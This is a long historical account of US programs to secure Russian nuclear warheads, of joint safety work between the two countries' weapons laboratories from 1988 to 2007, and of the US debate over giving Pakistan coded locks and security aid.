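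Guard screening addressed the risk of insiders helping intruders, which fences do little to prevent. Soldiers who work at a depot are already allowed inside, and recruiting one who is drunk or in debt may be easier than storming the depot. American officials told GAO that the Russian ministry was using the testing equipment and took the problem seriously. The program also supplied shooting ranges and simulators so that guards could practise stopping intruders.

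### The 12th Main Directorate and its fences

The 12th Main Directorate of the Russian Ministry of Defense (12th GUMO) looks after warheads and runs the large national storage sites. It would not tell the Americans how many sites it had or where they were, only that it needed 123 kilometres of fencing for 52 locations. The US Department of Defense bought all of the three-layer fencing, with sensors, and began delivery in late 1997. The Russian ministry promised to install it at its own expense.

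In the spring of 2002 the ministry reported that it had installed 42 kilometres, about a third of the fence. It did not say at which sites or give a new completion date. The Pentagon estimated that experienced contractors would have charged about $1 million per kilometre, so the remaining 81 kilometres would have cost roughly $81 million. The ministry did not have the money, and the Pentagon would not pay for work that its staff could not inspect. Both positions were reasonable, but they left most of the fence unbuilt more than four years after the first delivery.

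Fencing was the first step. The Americans divided the work at each site into quick improvements, which cost about $1 million and guarded mainly against outsiders, and comprehensive ones, which cost about $10 million and also guarded against insiders. The comprehensive work included systems to control who entered a site and to detect unauthorized entry to the warhead bunkers. Before designing these systems, engineers had to visit each site to study its weak points. American officials asked to see the perimeter, gates and guard buildings, but did not need to enter the bunkers.

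By the spring of 2003, Russia's Ministry of Defense had let the U.S. Department of Defense into only two of its warhead sites, both used for demonstrations. Visits were a risk for Russia because a visitor who studies a depot's weak points learns how to attack it, and the depot's location would be valuable to enemy planners. GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* testimony that spring recorded Russia's explanation that it was protecting its national security.

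The Department of Energy fared much better because it worked with the Russian Navy, which asked for its help with warheads in 1998. By January 2003 it had made quick improvements at 33 of the 36 naval sites on its list and finished comprehensive improvements at eight. Its staff had visited some sites up to four times but had not seen nine of the 33. GAO's auditors visited two naval sites and saw the new barriers, fences and guard towers.

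Nobody knows for certain why the Russian Navy was more open than the 12th Main Directorate. Officials suggested to GAO that the Navy found it easier to admit civilian experts than American military personnel, or that Russian law treated the directorate's storage sites as more sensitive. Pentagon officials considered warheads most vulnerable at rail transfer points, where crews move them between trains and trucks, but the Pentagon had no plan to protect these points because the directorate had told it little about them.

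### Substitutes for a visit

The two governments found several partial ways around the problem, including audits. Agreements with Russia allowed the Americans to audit each Nunn-Lugar project up to three times a year, according to GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* of September 1995. The Pentagon chose the armored blankets as the model for its first audit plan. Blankets suited an audit because Russian officers could bring them to a convenient place, where inspectors could count them without learning where the warheads were. The same method could not work for a fence, which has to stay at the site it protects.

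Another substitute was a test centre near Moscow, where the Pentagon spent $35 million evaluating security systems and Russian troops could train on them. Testing and training there could show that a sensor worked in the Russian climate and that the guards understood it, but not whether a depot in Siberia had received one.

At Snezhinsk, one of Russia's two weapons design centres, the US Department of Energy used video and photographs to assess part of a building that held nuclear material and was closed to department staff. The images gave more information than a written assurance, but staff at the site chose what to show. The department had earlier spent about $1 million on another Snezhinsk building that its staff had never entered, and it later tightened its rules to prevent a repeat. Laboratory scientists also looked for technical solutions, including TOBOS, a monitoring project under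 the 1994 Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX).

The main breakthrough came on 21 February 2003, when the two defense ministries signed a protocol giving American representatives limited access to warhead sites where the Russian ministry asked for help. The Pentagon already had an $83 million contract to install comprehensive security systems at eight sites, so work could begin soon afterwards. Russia still decided which sites to offer, but the protocol allowed the Americans to check the work they paid for.

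The same dispute recurred over the Fissile Material Storage Facility, a large store for nuclear material from dismantled warheads. In September 1996 GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* warned that the two governments had not agreed how the Americans could observe Russia's use of the building. They still had not agreed in 2003, although the Pentagon had by then committed $349 million. Russia had also begun limiting the project to ten Americans in the entire region at a time, which delayed completion.

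### Bratislava and the 2008 deadline

Access widened again after Presidents George W. Bush and Vladimir Putin met in Bratislava, Slovakia, in February 2005 and issued a joint statement on nuclear security. Russia then offered 15 more warhead sites. The Department of Energy took responsibility for seven and the Department of Defense for eight, which brought the planned total to 97. In 2006 the presidents reaffirmed that the work would be complete by the end of 2008.

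By the end of September 2006, the two departments had finished work at 62 sites. The table shows how they divided the sites, according to GAO.

| Department | Permanent sites finished | Temporary sites finished | Sites remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 8 | 42 | 23 |
| Defense | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| Total | 17 | 45 | 35 |

Temporary sites include the rail transfer points. Permanent sites have storage bunkers, and 24 of the 35 remaining sites were permanent. The count of 62 completed sites out of 97 therefore made the program look closer to completion than it was. The two departments had spent about $920 million on Russian warhead security since 1995, including more than $125 million on transport. They faced harsh weather at remote sites, and few contractors were available because the Ministry of Defense had to clear every company. American officials nevertheless announced at the end of 2008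 that they had met the deadline.

The departments had also learned to work together. In 2003 GAO had criticized them for following different policies and buying different alarm systems. By 2007 they used common designs for similar sites and sometimes wrote to the Russian ministry jointly. Pentagon officials said a common design made it easier to refuse Russian requests for extra items.

### Whether the aid paid for new weapons

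Critics in Congress and outside it objected that the aid was fungible. If the United States paid to guard or dismantle old weapons, Russia could spend the money it saved on new ones. Russia did keep modernizing, and deployed a new intercontinental missile, the Topol-M, in the late 1990s. But it might have built the missile without American aid. The relevant amount is:

Money freed = value of the aid × share that Russia would otherwise have spent itself

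The fencing suggests that this share was low in the 1990s. Russia received the fencing free but did not find the money to install most of it, so it was unlikely to have bought fencing with its own money. Much of the aid also consisted of goods, such as Kevlar blankets, which the Ministry of Defense could not use to pay for missiles.

The critics' argument is stronger for the rail tariffs. The United States paid one Russian ministry for a service to another, so the money went directly to the Russian state. If the Ministry of Defense would otherwise have paid for the shipments itself, the American payments freed that money for other uses. The ministry said it would not have found the money, and outsiders could not check this.

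The aid was too small to have determined what Russia built. The $920 million comes to about $80 million a year, while Russia's official defense budget had passed $20 billion by 2006. But the objection became stronger over time. Oil income had revived the Russian economy, and in September 2006 the deputy head of Russia's atomic energy agency said the country no longer needed American assistance. American aid in those years probably replaced more Russian spending than it had in the 1990s.

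A related worry was that the equipment might make Russian forces more capable. In January 2003 the White House largely barred help to operational sites, where crews handle warheads for training or deployment. The Department of Energy had already made improvements at 24 such naval sites, including submarine piers, and had to give up most of its plans for further work at operational sites. The department had argued that guarding these sites did not strengthen the Russian military, and pointed out that Russia used some of them to take weapons out of service, but GAO took no position on the issue.

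The department had the better argument about fences, because a fence around a pier does not help a submarine sail or fire sooner, and a warhead stolen from the pier is as dangerous as one stolen from a depot. The worry was more serious for railcars, which can carry warheads to a missile base as easily as to a dismantlement plant. So the Pentagon hesitated when Russia asked for new railcars in the early 2000s, but by early 2007 it was buying up to 100.

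Congress had tried to guard against misuse by requiring the president to certify each year that Russia met certain conditions, including compliance with arms control agreements. In January 2002 the Bush administration declined to certify this, which stopped new contracts for warhead security for eight months. Congress then let the president waive the requirement. The pause put little visible pressure on Russia, but it delayed the contract for the eight storage sites, a contract the United States wanted for its own protection.

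### What inspections could prove

The records provide solid evidence of deliveries. American officials bought the equipment, shipped it and in many cases saw it installed. They also know that Russian troops used the containers on shipments that the United States paid for. The evidence of daily use is much weaker, because an inspector who visits a gate on an agreed date can see that the alarm is connected, but not whether the guards switch it off at night to avoid false alarms.

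Later visits were meant to answer part of that question. At one nuclear material site, the Department of Energy finished its improvements in 1998 but had no access from 1999 to 2002. When its staff returned, they found the equipment in severe disrepair and had to spend about $800,000 to fix it. The site held nuclear material, not warheads, but fences and sensors at warhead sites need maintenance too.

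By early 2007 the two departments still had no agreement on follow-up visits to 44 permanent warhead sites, although GAO's table of sites adds up to only 41. Without visits, officials could not tell whether Russia was maintaining the systems. The departments built regional centres to train Russian technicians, including one near Murmansk that opened in 2005, so that the equipment would last after American money stopped. In 2006 the Russian atomic agency barred GAO's auditors from every facility it controlled, including some that GAO staff had seen on earlier reviews, because the auditors were not on an agreed list of 185 people. The Ministry of Defense refused GAO a visit to a naval warhead site, citing military exercises.

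The lack of any known theft of a Russian warhead is weak evidence that the equipment worked, though supporters of the program often cite it. Suppose, as an invented example, that the chance of at least one theft over two decades would have been 20 percent without American help and was 2 percent with it. The help would have cut the risk tenfold, but it would have raised the chance of seeing no theft only from 80 percent to 98 percent. Two decades without a theft would therefore be only about 1.2 times as likely if the program worked this well as if it did nothing.

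Outsiders also might not have heard about a missing warhead. In 1997 Alexander Lebed, a former secretary of Russia's Security Council, claimed that dozens of portable nuclear devices were missing. Russian officials denied it and no such device has ever turned up, but no outsider could check the count at the time. Thieves did take weapon-usable material from Russian institutes in the early 1990s. In October 1992, for example, police caught a worker from a nuclear plant in Podolsk with 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. None of the known cases involved warheads or warhead parts, which suggests that Russia guarded its weapons better than its weapon-usable material even before most of the American equipment arrived. That makes it even harder to credit the program with the absence of known warhead thefts.

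A better argument for the equipment is that it makes warheads harder to steal. A three-layer fence with working sensors gives guards more warning than a broken fence, and a warhead locked in a steel container takes longer to steal than one in a plain wagon. These improvements almost certainly reduced the risk of theft for as long as Russian troops maintained and used them. The size of the original risk, and therefore the value of the American spending, remains a matter of judgement.

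### How the work ended

The Pentagon and the Department of Energy had always intended to withdraw. The Pentagon planned to stop paying for upkeep at warhead sites in 2011. The Department of Energy planned to continue until 2013, the year by which Congress wanted Russia to support its nuclear security systems without help. Political relations then led both departments to withdraw more completely than they had planned.

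The Nunn-Lugar program operated in Russia under a June 1992 agreement that the two governments had extended more than once. In October 2012 Russia announced that it would not extend the agreement again on the existing terms. It could now pay for its own security, and it had come to resent foreign inspectors and rules that protected American contractors from liability. The Obama administration had still requested around $880 million for threat reduction and nonproliferation in the former Soviet Union for the 2013 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance*, which listed Russian willingness to grant access among the questions that remained open.

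The agreement expired in June 2013. A narrower arrangement let some work on nuclear material continue, but the Russian Ministry of Defense did not take part, so American work on warhead security ended. Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014, and both governments cut back what was left. At the end of that year, Russian officials told the Americans that Russia would stop most of the remaining joint work at nuclear material sites.

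Since then, the United States has known very little about how well Russia maintains the equipment. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2020) reached this conclusion about nuclear material sites, where American access had been wider than at most warhead depots. Some of the people GAO consulted thought cooperation might still be possible, but Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made it much harder to pursue.

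There is no public sign that the two governments resumed work on warhead security in 2025 or 2026. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the numerical limits of New START, the last treaty restricting both countries' strategic arsenals, for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not cover how either country guards its weapons. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its inspections, which had given each side regular access to some of the other's nuclear bases, had stopped in 2020.

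## Joint work by American and Russian weapons laboratories, 1988–2007

While the Pentagon was shipping blankets and fences to Russia, the two countries' warhead designers also began to work together. Many had spent their careers studying the other side's weapons, but few had met their counterparts before the late 1980s. By 1994 they were visiting each other's laboratories, and their governments had signed an agreement on warhead safety that lasted ten years.

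Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from the people who did it. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, collected their papers and recollections in *Doomed to Cooperate*, published in 2016. The title comes from Lev Ryabev, a former Russian first deputy minister of atomic energy. Toevs (2023), in *Cooperation in a Closed Nuclear City*, quotes him saying that the two countries' weapons scientists "were doomed to work on these things together". The fullest account of the warhead safety program is *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (2023), an online copy of a chapter with more than twenty contributors. The contributors are judging their own work, mostly in reply to friendly questions and up to twenty years later, but they disagree on several points.

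### Measuring each other's explosions

American and Soviet weapons scientists first worked together on a large scale in the Joint Verification Experiment (JVE) of 1988, in which each country let the other measure one of its nuclear explosions from close by. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet tests accurately from abroad. For the experiment, Soviet specialists went to the Nevada test site for a test on 17 August, and Americans went to Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, for one on 14 September.

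The Americans favoured a hydrodynamic method, which uses a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave from the explosion crushes the cable from the nearest end, and instruments record how quickly it shortens. The speed depends on the yield and the type of rock. In the same rock, an explosion with eight times the yield drives its shock front twice as far in twice the time.

The cable also picks up an electromagnetic pulse from the bomb, and the Soviet side worried that the Americans could learn secrets from it. Evgeny Avrorin, a leading scientist at VNIITF, the weapons institute in Snezhinsk, recalled that his colleagues at first found it hard to explain this worry without revealing something sensitive. The two sides then realized that they could measure the yield without the high-frequency part of the pulse and use a filter to remove it. The Soviet side therefore did not have to rely on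 an American promise to ignore that part of the signal.

The experiment helped the two governments agree on how to verify the treaty, which they ratified in 1990. Avrorin considered the experiment decisive for all the later cooperation. Rodion Voznyuk, whose unit at Snezhinsk had compared the Soviet stockpile with those of other nuclear powers, had expected its importance to fade. That was reasonable, since the directors of the two countries' weapons laboratories did not exchange visits until February 1992. But some of the people involved in the experiment took part in the later cooperation. Paul White of Los Alamos, for example, had met Soviet specialists during the negotiations over the experiment and later became his laboratory's main contact for the Nunn-Lugar program.

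### From containers to symposia

In November 1991 Viktor Mikhailov, soon to be Russia's minister of atomic energy, led a Soviet delegation to Washington. He was most interested in emergency equipment and containers for plutonium. The work on containers went to Sandia, the laboratory that designs most of the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, including their locks. This work was sensitive because the Americans had to know how large the Russian plutonium cores were and how much heat they gave off.

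Rady Ilkaev of VNIIEF, the weapons institute in Sarov, led a Russian group to Sandia in December 1992 to review the design. Russian specialists also visited Los Alamos that month, where they asked to talk separately about dismantling warheads. They said dismantlement was on schedule but some problems might slow it down. White passed the request on to Washington, which did not reply for months.

The laboratories continued without a formal agreement. Roger Hagengruber, a vice president of Sandia, set aside $1 million from the weapons program for joint work. His colleague David Nokes proposed workshops on "surety", an American term for safety and security together, that would not deal with actual weapons. Nokes recalled that a few officials in Washington were willing to approve, with nobody willing to refuse. By the end of September 1993, the laboratories had 40 projects under way with Russian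 colleagues, worth $500,000 in total.

Six Americans met about thirty Russians in Ekaterinburg in July 1993 to plan the workshops. White remembered that the Russians greeted the Americans at the top of the stairs with a shout of "Colleagues!" *Surety Technology Symposia 1993-1994* describes the four meetings the two sides then held.

| Date | Place | Main subject | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 1993 | Snezhinsk | Assessing risk | More than 170 experts |
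| October–November 1993 | Albuquerque, New Mexico | Accident-resistant containers and safe transport | Nearly 60 Americans and 25 Russians |
| January–February 1994 | Sarov | Handling hazardous materials | 60 papers |
| 1994 | Pleasanton, California | Safety of high explosives | Not recorded |

The participants avoided anything specific to a weapon. They could discuss how to estimate the chance of a truck fire, or how a container behaves in a fire, without saying what the container held. At Snezhinsk they were already hinting that they could help each other more if allowed to discuss more sensitive but still unclassified subjects. The 23 American participants who went to Sarov, a closed city, had never been there before.

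### What the 1994 agreement allowed

The Russians presented a draft agreement in October 1993, right after the first symposium. Formal negotiations began the following February and took only three rounds. On 16 December 1994 Mikhailov and the American secretary of energy, Hazel O'Leary, signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange (WSSX), which came into force on 1 June 1995.

*Agreement Between the Government of the United States of America* (1994) put a steering committee in charge of the program. Its members came from the US Departments of Energy and Defense and from Russia's Ministries of Atomic Energy and Defense. They had to agree unanimously, so Russia's Ministry of Defense, which was keeping the Pentagon out of nearly all its warhead depots, could block any project. A coordinating group drafted plans for the committee's approval and could set up working groups of specialists.

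The agreement covered three subjects, each assigned to a working group with one American and one Russian chair. Los Alamos and VNIIEF led the group on safety during dismantlement. Sandia and VNIIA, a weapons institute in Moscow that did work similar to Sandia's, led the group on protecting warheads "through external means". Livermore, the third American weapons laboratory, and VNIITF led the group on sensitive information, which also covered accident response. Part of its task was to recommend what the two countries could safely publish about warheads, since both wanted to keep design information from other states.

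Under WSSX the two sides could exchange only unclassified information, though either could mark an item as sensitive and restrict who saw it. Two months before the agreement, Congress had amended the Atomic Energy Act to let the government share some secret data with a country such as Russia, but WSSX did not use this authority. Keeping to unclassified information made the agreement easier to conclude but ruled out sharing the design of an American lock.

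Each side was supposed to pay its own costs unless they agreed otherwise, but the Russian institutes had little money, and American contracts paid for much of the work. Olga Vorontsova of VNIIEF said her institute financed some projects itself, but that the unequal contributions were a constant source of tension.

The two governments added a second framework in June 1996, after President Clinton approved wider cooperation with Russia on keeping nuclear stockpiles safe without nuclear tests. The American official Jerry Freedman had asked Ryabev what worried him most about maintaining Russian weapons under a test ban, and Ryabev answered, "People." He explained that small changes would build up in the weapons, and designers who had never tested one would not be able to judge the effects. The American laboratories also feared this loss of tacit knowledge.

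### Accidents and dismantlement

Much of the work under WSSX consisted of workshops. At a workshop in Sarov in June 1997, specialists discussed how each country organizes its response to a nuclear weapon accident, how to predict the consequences and how to handle a damaged weapon. Later meetings covered lightning protection and the threat from insiders. After a wildfire reached Los Alamos in 2000, the laboratories held seminars on protecting nuclear sites from fire.

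VNIIEF and Sandia also worked on tamper-indicating devices, seals that show whether someone has opened a container, and developed a commercial version with an American company. *Nuclear Weapons*, a page from an online history of the laboratories' cooperation, reports more than 36 counterterrorism projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

In June 2000, a workshop in Sarov was devoted to removing high explosive that had stuck to other parts of a warhead, a subject the Russians had raised at Los Alamos in December 1992. Livermore scientists explained that prying the explosive off is dangerous, so they dissolved it with dimethyl sulfoxide, a common industrial solvent. The Russian specialists said at once that the United States had "given us a gift", according to Jeff Richardson of Livermore.

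The solvent, which was useful for taking weapons apart, was the most specific help the participants describe, and it dealt with the inside of a warhead. The chemical was easy to buy, so the useful part was knowing that it worked and how to use it. None of the roundtable contributors reports whether Russian dismantlement plants adopted it. John Ruminer, who led the American delegation, was confident afterward that Russian dismantlement procedures were as rigorous as American ones, but he was relying on what the Russians chose to present, as State Department officials had done in the talks with France.

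### TOBOS and the monitoring of containers

The largest joint project on protecting warheads aimed to monitor them in their containers. It began as AMIS, the Automated Monitoring and Inventory System, which Sandia and VNIIA started planning in 1998. TOBOS, a later project named after the Russian words for technologies to keep dangerous systems safe, was meant to move AMIS from the laboratory to a military site. The two institutes worked on the physical security and inventory of warheads, although both also had experts in the devices inside them.

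The laboratories first built an imitation warhead depot, which opened in the south of Moscow in December 1999. *Weapon Storage Technology Demonstration Facility*, by Mann, Sviridov and Zimovets, describes how it worked. A truck brought in a container, and a crane unloaded it. In the next room, staff inspected the container, checked its contents, attached a monitoring device and entered it in the inventory. They then took it to its assigned place in a restricted-access vault.

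From there, the device regularly reported whether the container was secure and still accounted for. The reports went to an alarm station on the site and to VNIIA's main laboratory, 15 kilometres away. A thief would have had to deceive observers in another part of the city as well as the local guards. The system could also reveal a theft by an insider much sooner than occasional counts of the warheads could. It could not stop anyone from setting off a warhead, so it could not replace a lock.

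The imitation depot avoided the problem that had delayed the American fences. It was an unclassified model of operations at Russian military depots, so American engineers could see the procedures without learning where any warheads were. Russian officers could try the equipment and object if it made normal work too difficult, and engineers could quickly rearrange it.

Russian weapons institutes and companies designed AMIS. Sandia had its own system, the T-1, but the Russian military had good reason to refuse American hardware for its warhead containers. The 12th Main Directorate, the custodian of Russia's warheads, would not tell the Americans where its depots were, and a device that regularly sends out signals could hide a second transmitter that would reveal a depot's location. To use American units, the directorate would have had to either trust the Americans or take apart and check every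 unit.

The laboratories could still compare the two systems. Sandia sent a T-1 to VNIIA for testing, and VNIIA sent an AMIS to Sandia. Sandia's engineers could examine the Russian equipment this way, although they could not see it in a depot. Andrey Sviridov of VNIIA said both systems worked and did much the same things, but he helped to develop AMIS, so his assessment is not independent.

The directorate then offered a Ministry of Defense research centre in northern Saint Petersburg for the TOBOS tests, where engineers tried versions for storage sites, trucks and trains. Sviridov thought this may have been the only WSSX work in which the directorate took an active part. The Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency also participated.

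It is unclear whether Russia put TOBOS into regular use. Sviridov said that after the joint project ended, work continued at Ministry of Defense facilities to introduce some of the technologies it had tested. He did not name the technologies or the facilities, or say whether the work was completed. His remark is evidence that the ministry found some of the technologies worth adopting, but not that Russian depots use TOBOS to monitor their warheads.

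### What did not pass

No public evidence shows that an American design for a permissive action link (PAL) or an environmental sensing device (ESD) reached Russia through this work. Such designs were classified and therefore outside the WSSX agreement, whose section on protecting warheads covered only external means. The closest sign of interest is in the 54 proposals that VNIIA sent the Americans in October 1994, whose subjects included "safety components". The two sides signed the first eight contracts in February 1995, but no participant describes a joint design for a lock or a sensor.

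The specialists discussed locks to some extent. White has described talking about the locks' features through something close to negative guidance, the method French officials wanted Washington to use in the 1970s. Russia already had locks on its weapons, so such comments would probably have helped it refine them.

The Russians also limited what they shared. When Arkady Brish, a veteran designer at VNIIA, went to lecture at Sandia, Mikhailov told him to explain broad approaches but not details. Vorontsova described three kinds of information: some that could go anywhere in the world, some that could pass only between American and Russian specialists, and some that could not be exchanged at all. WSSX mostly dealt with the second kind, and she considered the procedures for handling it one of the program's achievements.

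The United States also refused to provide fast computers. After a meeting between Mikhailov and O'Leary, the Russians believed they would get some, but the State and Commerce Departments prohibited the transfer. Such machines can help scientists judge whether an old warhead is still safe, but also help them design a new one. Nixon had accepted a similar risk when he let France buy more powerful computers in 1971, but France was an ally. According to Freedman, the refusal to supply Russia caused resentment for several years.

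The participants disagree about how much Russia had to learn. Ilkaev said the Americans were ahead in the technical means of safety and that he had come to study their methods. Vorontsova said early contacts had shown that neither side had a critical advantage in its designs. They may have been talking about different fields. If Ilkaev was right about safety devices, the restrictions blocked some of the help that Russia could have used most.

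### How the scientists came to trust each other

Most participants credit their success mainly to personal trust. In *The Human Dimension*, Kassianova and Hecker (2023) call personal relationships integral to the cooperation. White thought trust came from meeting the same people repeatedly, first during the Joint Verification Experiment, then in the work on containers and finally at the symposia. Voznyuk added that the workshops showed Russian security officials that scientists could talk without breaking the rules.

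Both sides also had more practical reasons to cooperate. Yuri Barmakov, who directed VNIIA, admitted that his institute's first motives were curiosity and money, and said that even a modest contract was a great help at the time. Voznyuk agreed that Russia was in economic difficulty but denied that money was the main reason. Ilkaev also credited the leaders of both countries, whose approval spared the scientists most of the usual bureaucratic obstacles.

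The order of events gives some support to the argument about trust. The scientists had already held all four symposia before their governments signed WSSX, and White believed that this was why the negotiations went so quickly. But trust did not stop the work from shrinking in the early 2000s, when many of the same people were still on good terms but money and official approval became harder to get.

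There is little independent evidence of the program's results. American auditors closely studied the fences and containers of this period, but discussions of subjects such as lightning protection produced little that they could count. Brish said that Russia would have neglected weapon safety without the discussions with the Americans, while Ruminer found the Russians already rigorous. Both men admired their foreign colleagues, and neither gave a figure for how much the work reduced the risk of an accident.

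### Renewal in 2000 and expiry in 2005

WSSX ran for five years at a time. According to Hathaway's *Executive Agreements Database, Statement Regarding the Protocol with Russia Extending the Agreement*, the two governments extended it in Moscow on 3 June 2000, within days of the end of the first term. They also agreed, in deliberately ambiguous wording, to cooperate more broadly on warhead dismantlement. This allowed the laboratories to work on transparency, meaning ways for one country to confirm that the other is dismantling its warheads.

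Transparency work was more sensitive than safety work. A scientist can explain how to protect a warhead from lightning without discussing a particular warhead, but an inspector has to confirm that the object in a container is a real warhead. *The Computer Modeling System for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation*, by Voznyuk, Cane and colleagues, describes one project, which worked on software for assessing how inspections of dismantlement might run. Voznyuk later recalled that the authorities rejected some of the computer modelling and transparency work because it soon required specifics. White said the two governments had never used the laboratories' transparency methods in practice.

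In 2003 politicians told Voznyuk and his colleagues not to sign new contracts. WSSX expired in 2005 without a second renewal, and the participants disagree about why. Several Sandia engineers thought the program had lost focus by taking on arms control and bringing in laboratories that did not design weapons. Vorontsova also thought it had spread too widely, and said projects to create civilian jobs for weapons scientists had worried Rosatom, the successor to the atomic energy ministry. Hagengruber blamed government interference, along with companies and former officials who tried to profit from the Russians, which he said had hardened the attitude of Russia's security service.

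The two sides also disagreed about legal liability. Under the 1994 agreement, a side that used the other's information could not sue for any resulting damage. By the early 2000s the laboratories were also running contracts and costly experiments, and in 2006 the United States proposed separate documents on liability and intellectual property. During the long discussions that followed, the laboratories had no legal basis for new contracts. In 2008 Sergei Kiriyenko, then head of Rosatom, suggested dropping the broader wording of 2000 and negotiating a separate agreement on scientific research.

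Sandia had no new projects by 2006 and finished closing the old ones in 2009. Nokes and White later warned that many of the people who had built the contacts had retired or died, and that younger specialists had no similar program for getting to know their counterparts.

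## The debate over giving Pakistan coded locks, 1998–2007

American and Russian scientists could leave lock designs out of their joint work because Russia already had locks. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and had no coded locks that outsiders knew of, so American officials had to decide whether to offer it permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks used on American weapons. By 2007 the United States had given Pakistan fences, sensors and training but had refused to supply PALs, and Pakistan's leaders doubted they could trust an American lock.

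### From the 1998 tests to the attacks of 2001

India exploded a nuclear device on 11 May 1998 and several more soon afterwards. Durrani (2004), a retired Pakistani major general, recalls in *Pakistan's Strategic Thinking and the Role of Nuclear Weapons* that he was in Italy that day with the Balusa Group, a small group of Indians and Pakistanis who had been meeting since 1996 to improve relations between their countries. A senior Indian member learned of the test by telephone. When the Pakistani members got home, Pakistan was debating whether to respond, and on 28 May it tested several devices of its own.

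In 1998, officials in Washington debated whether to share security techniques with Pakistan, as David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007. Their article, reprinted in the USAF Counterproliferation Center's *CPC Outreach Journal* (2007), is the main public source on these decisions. The Clinton administration still hoped at the time to make Pakistan give up its weapons, and supplying locks for the warheads would have suggested that it expected Pakistan to keep them. In June 1998, the United States also voted for a UN Security Council resolution encouraging all states to prevent exports that could in any way assist the Indian and Pakistani weapons programs.

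In October 1999 General Pervez Musharraf, the army chief, overthrew Pakistan's elected government. Jeffrey Lewis, an American specialist on nuclear weapons, writes in *No PALs For Paks* (2007) that a friend argued in a 1999 newspaper article that the coup showed the need to declassify basic information about PALs. But a lock would have made little difference in this coup, because Musharraf had the army behind him and quickly took over the state, so any codes would have passed to him. A lock would have mattered more if the army had split, or if junior officers had not known whose orders to obey.

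Pakistani officials also asked Americans for help controlling their weapons. Unofficial dialogues were convenient for discussing this because nothing said there committed a government. The Balusa Group held its tenth session in Lahore in March 2002. The Sandia laboratory, whose Cooperative Monitoring Center worked with foreign specialists, published Durrani's report. Durrani interviewed American officials for it in the spring of 2003, and one told him that the security of Pakistan's nuclear assets was "probably the biggest concern".

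The attacks of 11 September 2001 made that concern more urgent. The United States needed Pakistan's cooperation for a war in neighbouring Afghanistan, and within weeks it lifted the sanctions it had imposed over the nuclear tests. Some officials feared that the Taliban, who ruled Afghanistan, would seek Pakistani weapons once the war began. In October Pakistan detained two retired nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Chaudhry Abdul Majeed, after reports that they had met Osama bin Laden in Afghanistan that summer. A coded lock would not have stopped the two men, who had no warhead, from sharing their knowledge.

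On 30 September 2001 the New York Times quoted two Pakistani officials who said that American military and intelligence officials had raised nuclear security with Pakistan. They also said that Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had "discussed nuclear safeguards" with Pakistanis in Washington. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security* (2001) reported that the American government at first denied holding such talks, and explained that safeguards could mean anything from training staff to physically protecting sites. The denials look misleading in hindsight, because the United States created a secret program of such safeguards after the September 11 attacks.

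### The secret package

The Bush administration spent almost $100 million on the program in six years and hid the money in secret parts of the federal budget. That was roughly $16 million a year, about a fifth of what the United States had been spending annually to secure Russian warheads. Known American aid to Pakistan over the same period came to about $10 billion, most of it for fighting the Taliban and al-Qaeda, so the program made up just under one percent of the total.

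The Departments of Energy and State designed the program and borrowed heavily from the earlier work in Russia. Much of the money went to physical security, such as fences and surveillance systems, and to equipment for tracking nuclear material if it left a secure area. Pakistan also received radiation detectors, helicopters and night-vision goggles. A Washington Post report cited in Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security* also lists intrusion detectors and identification systems. American instructors trained Pakistani personnel in the United States, and the program was paying for a training centre in Pakistan. American officials said in November 2007 that the centre was nowhere near completion, although it was due to open that year.

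All of this help was limited to training and equipment outside the weapon. Congress had made such work easier to fund openly. Joshi and Kassenova note in *Cooperative Threat Reduction and Pakistan* that in 2003 it authorized threat-reduction projects outside the former Soviet Union, and they ask whether that model could apply to Pakistan. The secret package was already under way when Congress acted.

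In many cases Pakistan would not show American officials how or where its staff used the equipment, because it did not want to reveal where its weapons were or how much new bomb material it was producing. The Americans had even less access than in Russia and relied largely on assurances. A former official in the program told Sanger and Broad that everything had taken too long "and you are never sure what you really accomplished".

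The lack of inspection mattered more for equipment that could be used elsewhere. A perimeter fence has little use away from the site it protects, but soldiers can use helicopters and night-vision goggles just as well against insurgents or on the Indian border. No public evidence shows that Pakistan diverted any of the equipment, but few Americans were able to check.

The program came under closer scrutiny after Musharraf declared emergency rule and suspended the constitution on 3 November 2007. American intelligence agencies began to re-examine how political disorder might cause Pakistan to lose control of a weapon, nuclear material or a scientist, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pakistan's nuclear arsenal a U.S. worry*. They had no new intelligence that Pakistan's controls were failing, and two intelligence assessments that month concluded that the arsenal was safe under current conditions.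 But analysts still had limited knowledge of the laboratories that enriched uranium, including the one once run by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had sold Pakistani nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

Lewis (2010), in *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile*, judged that American help had made the arsenal largely safe and secure "during peacetime". Fences and alarms protect weapons that stay in their depots. A lock inside the weapon would be most useful in a crisis, when crews may move warheads to aircraft and missiles, away from the equipment the United States had paid for.

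### Why the New York Times held the story

Sanger and Broad wrote that their newspaper had known details of the program for more than three years. It had delayed publication at the request of the Bush administration, which argued that early disclosure could hurt the effort to secure the weapons. In November 2007 the newspaper told the administration it was reconsidering the delay. It cited the turmoil in Pakistan, coverage in the Pakistani press and a presentation by Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran Pakistan's nuclear security effort and had acknowledged receiving "international" help. The White House withdrew its request within days, and the article appeared on 18 November.

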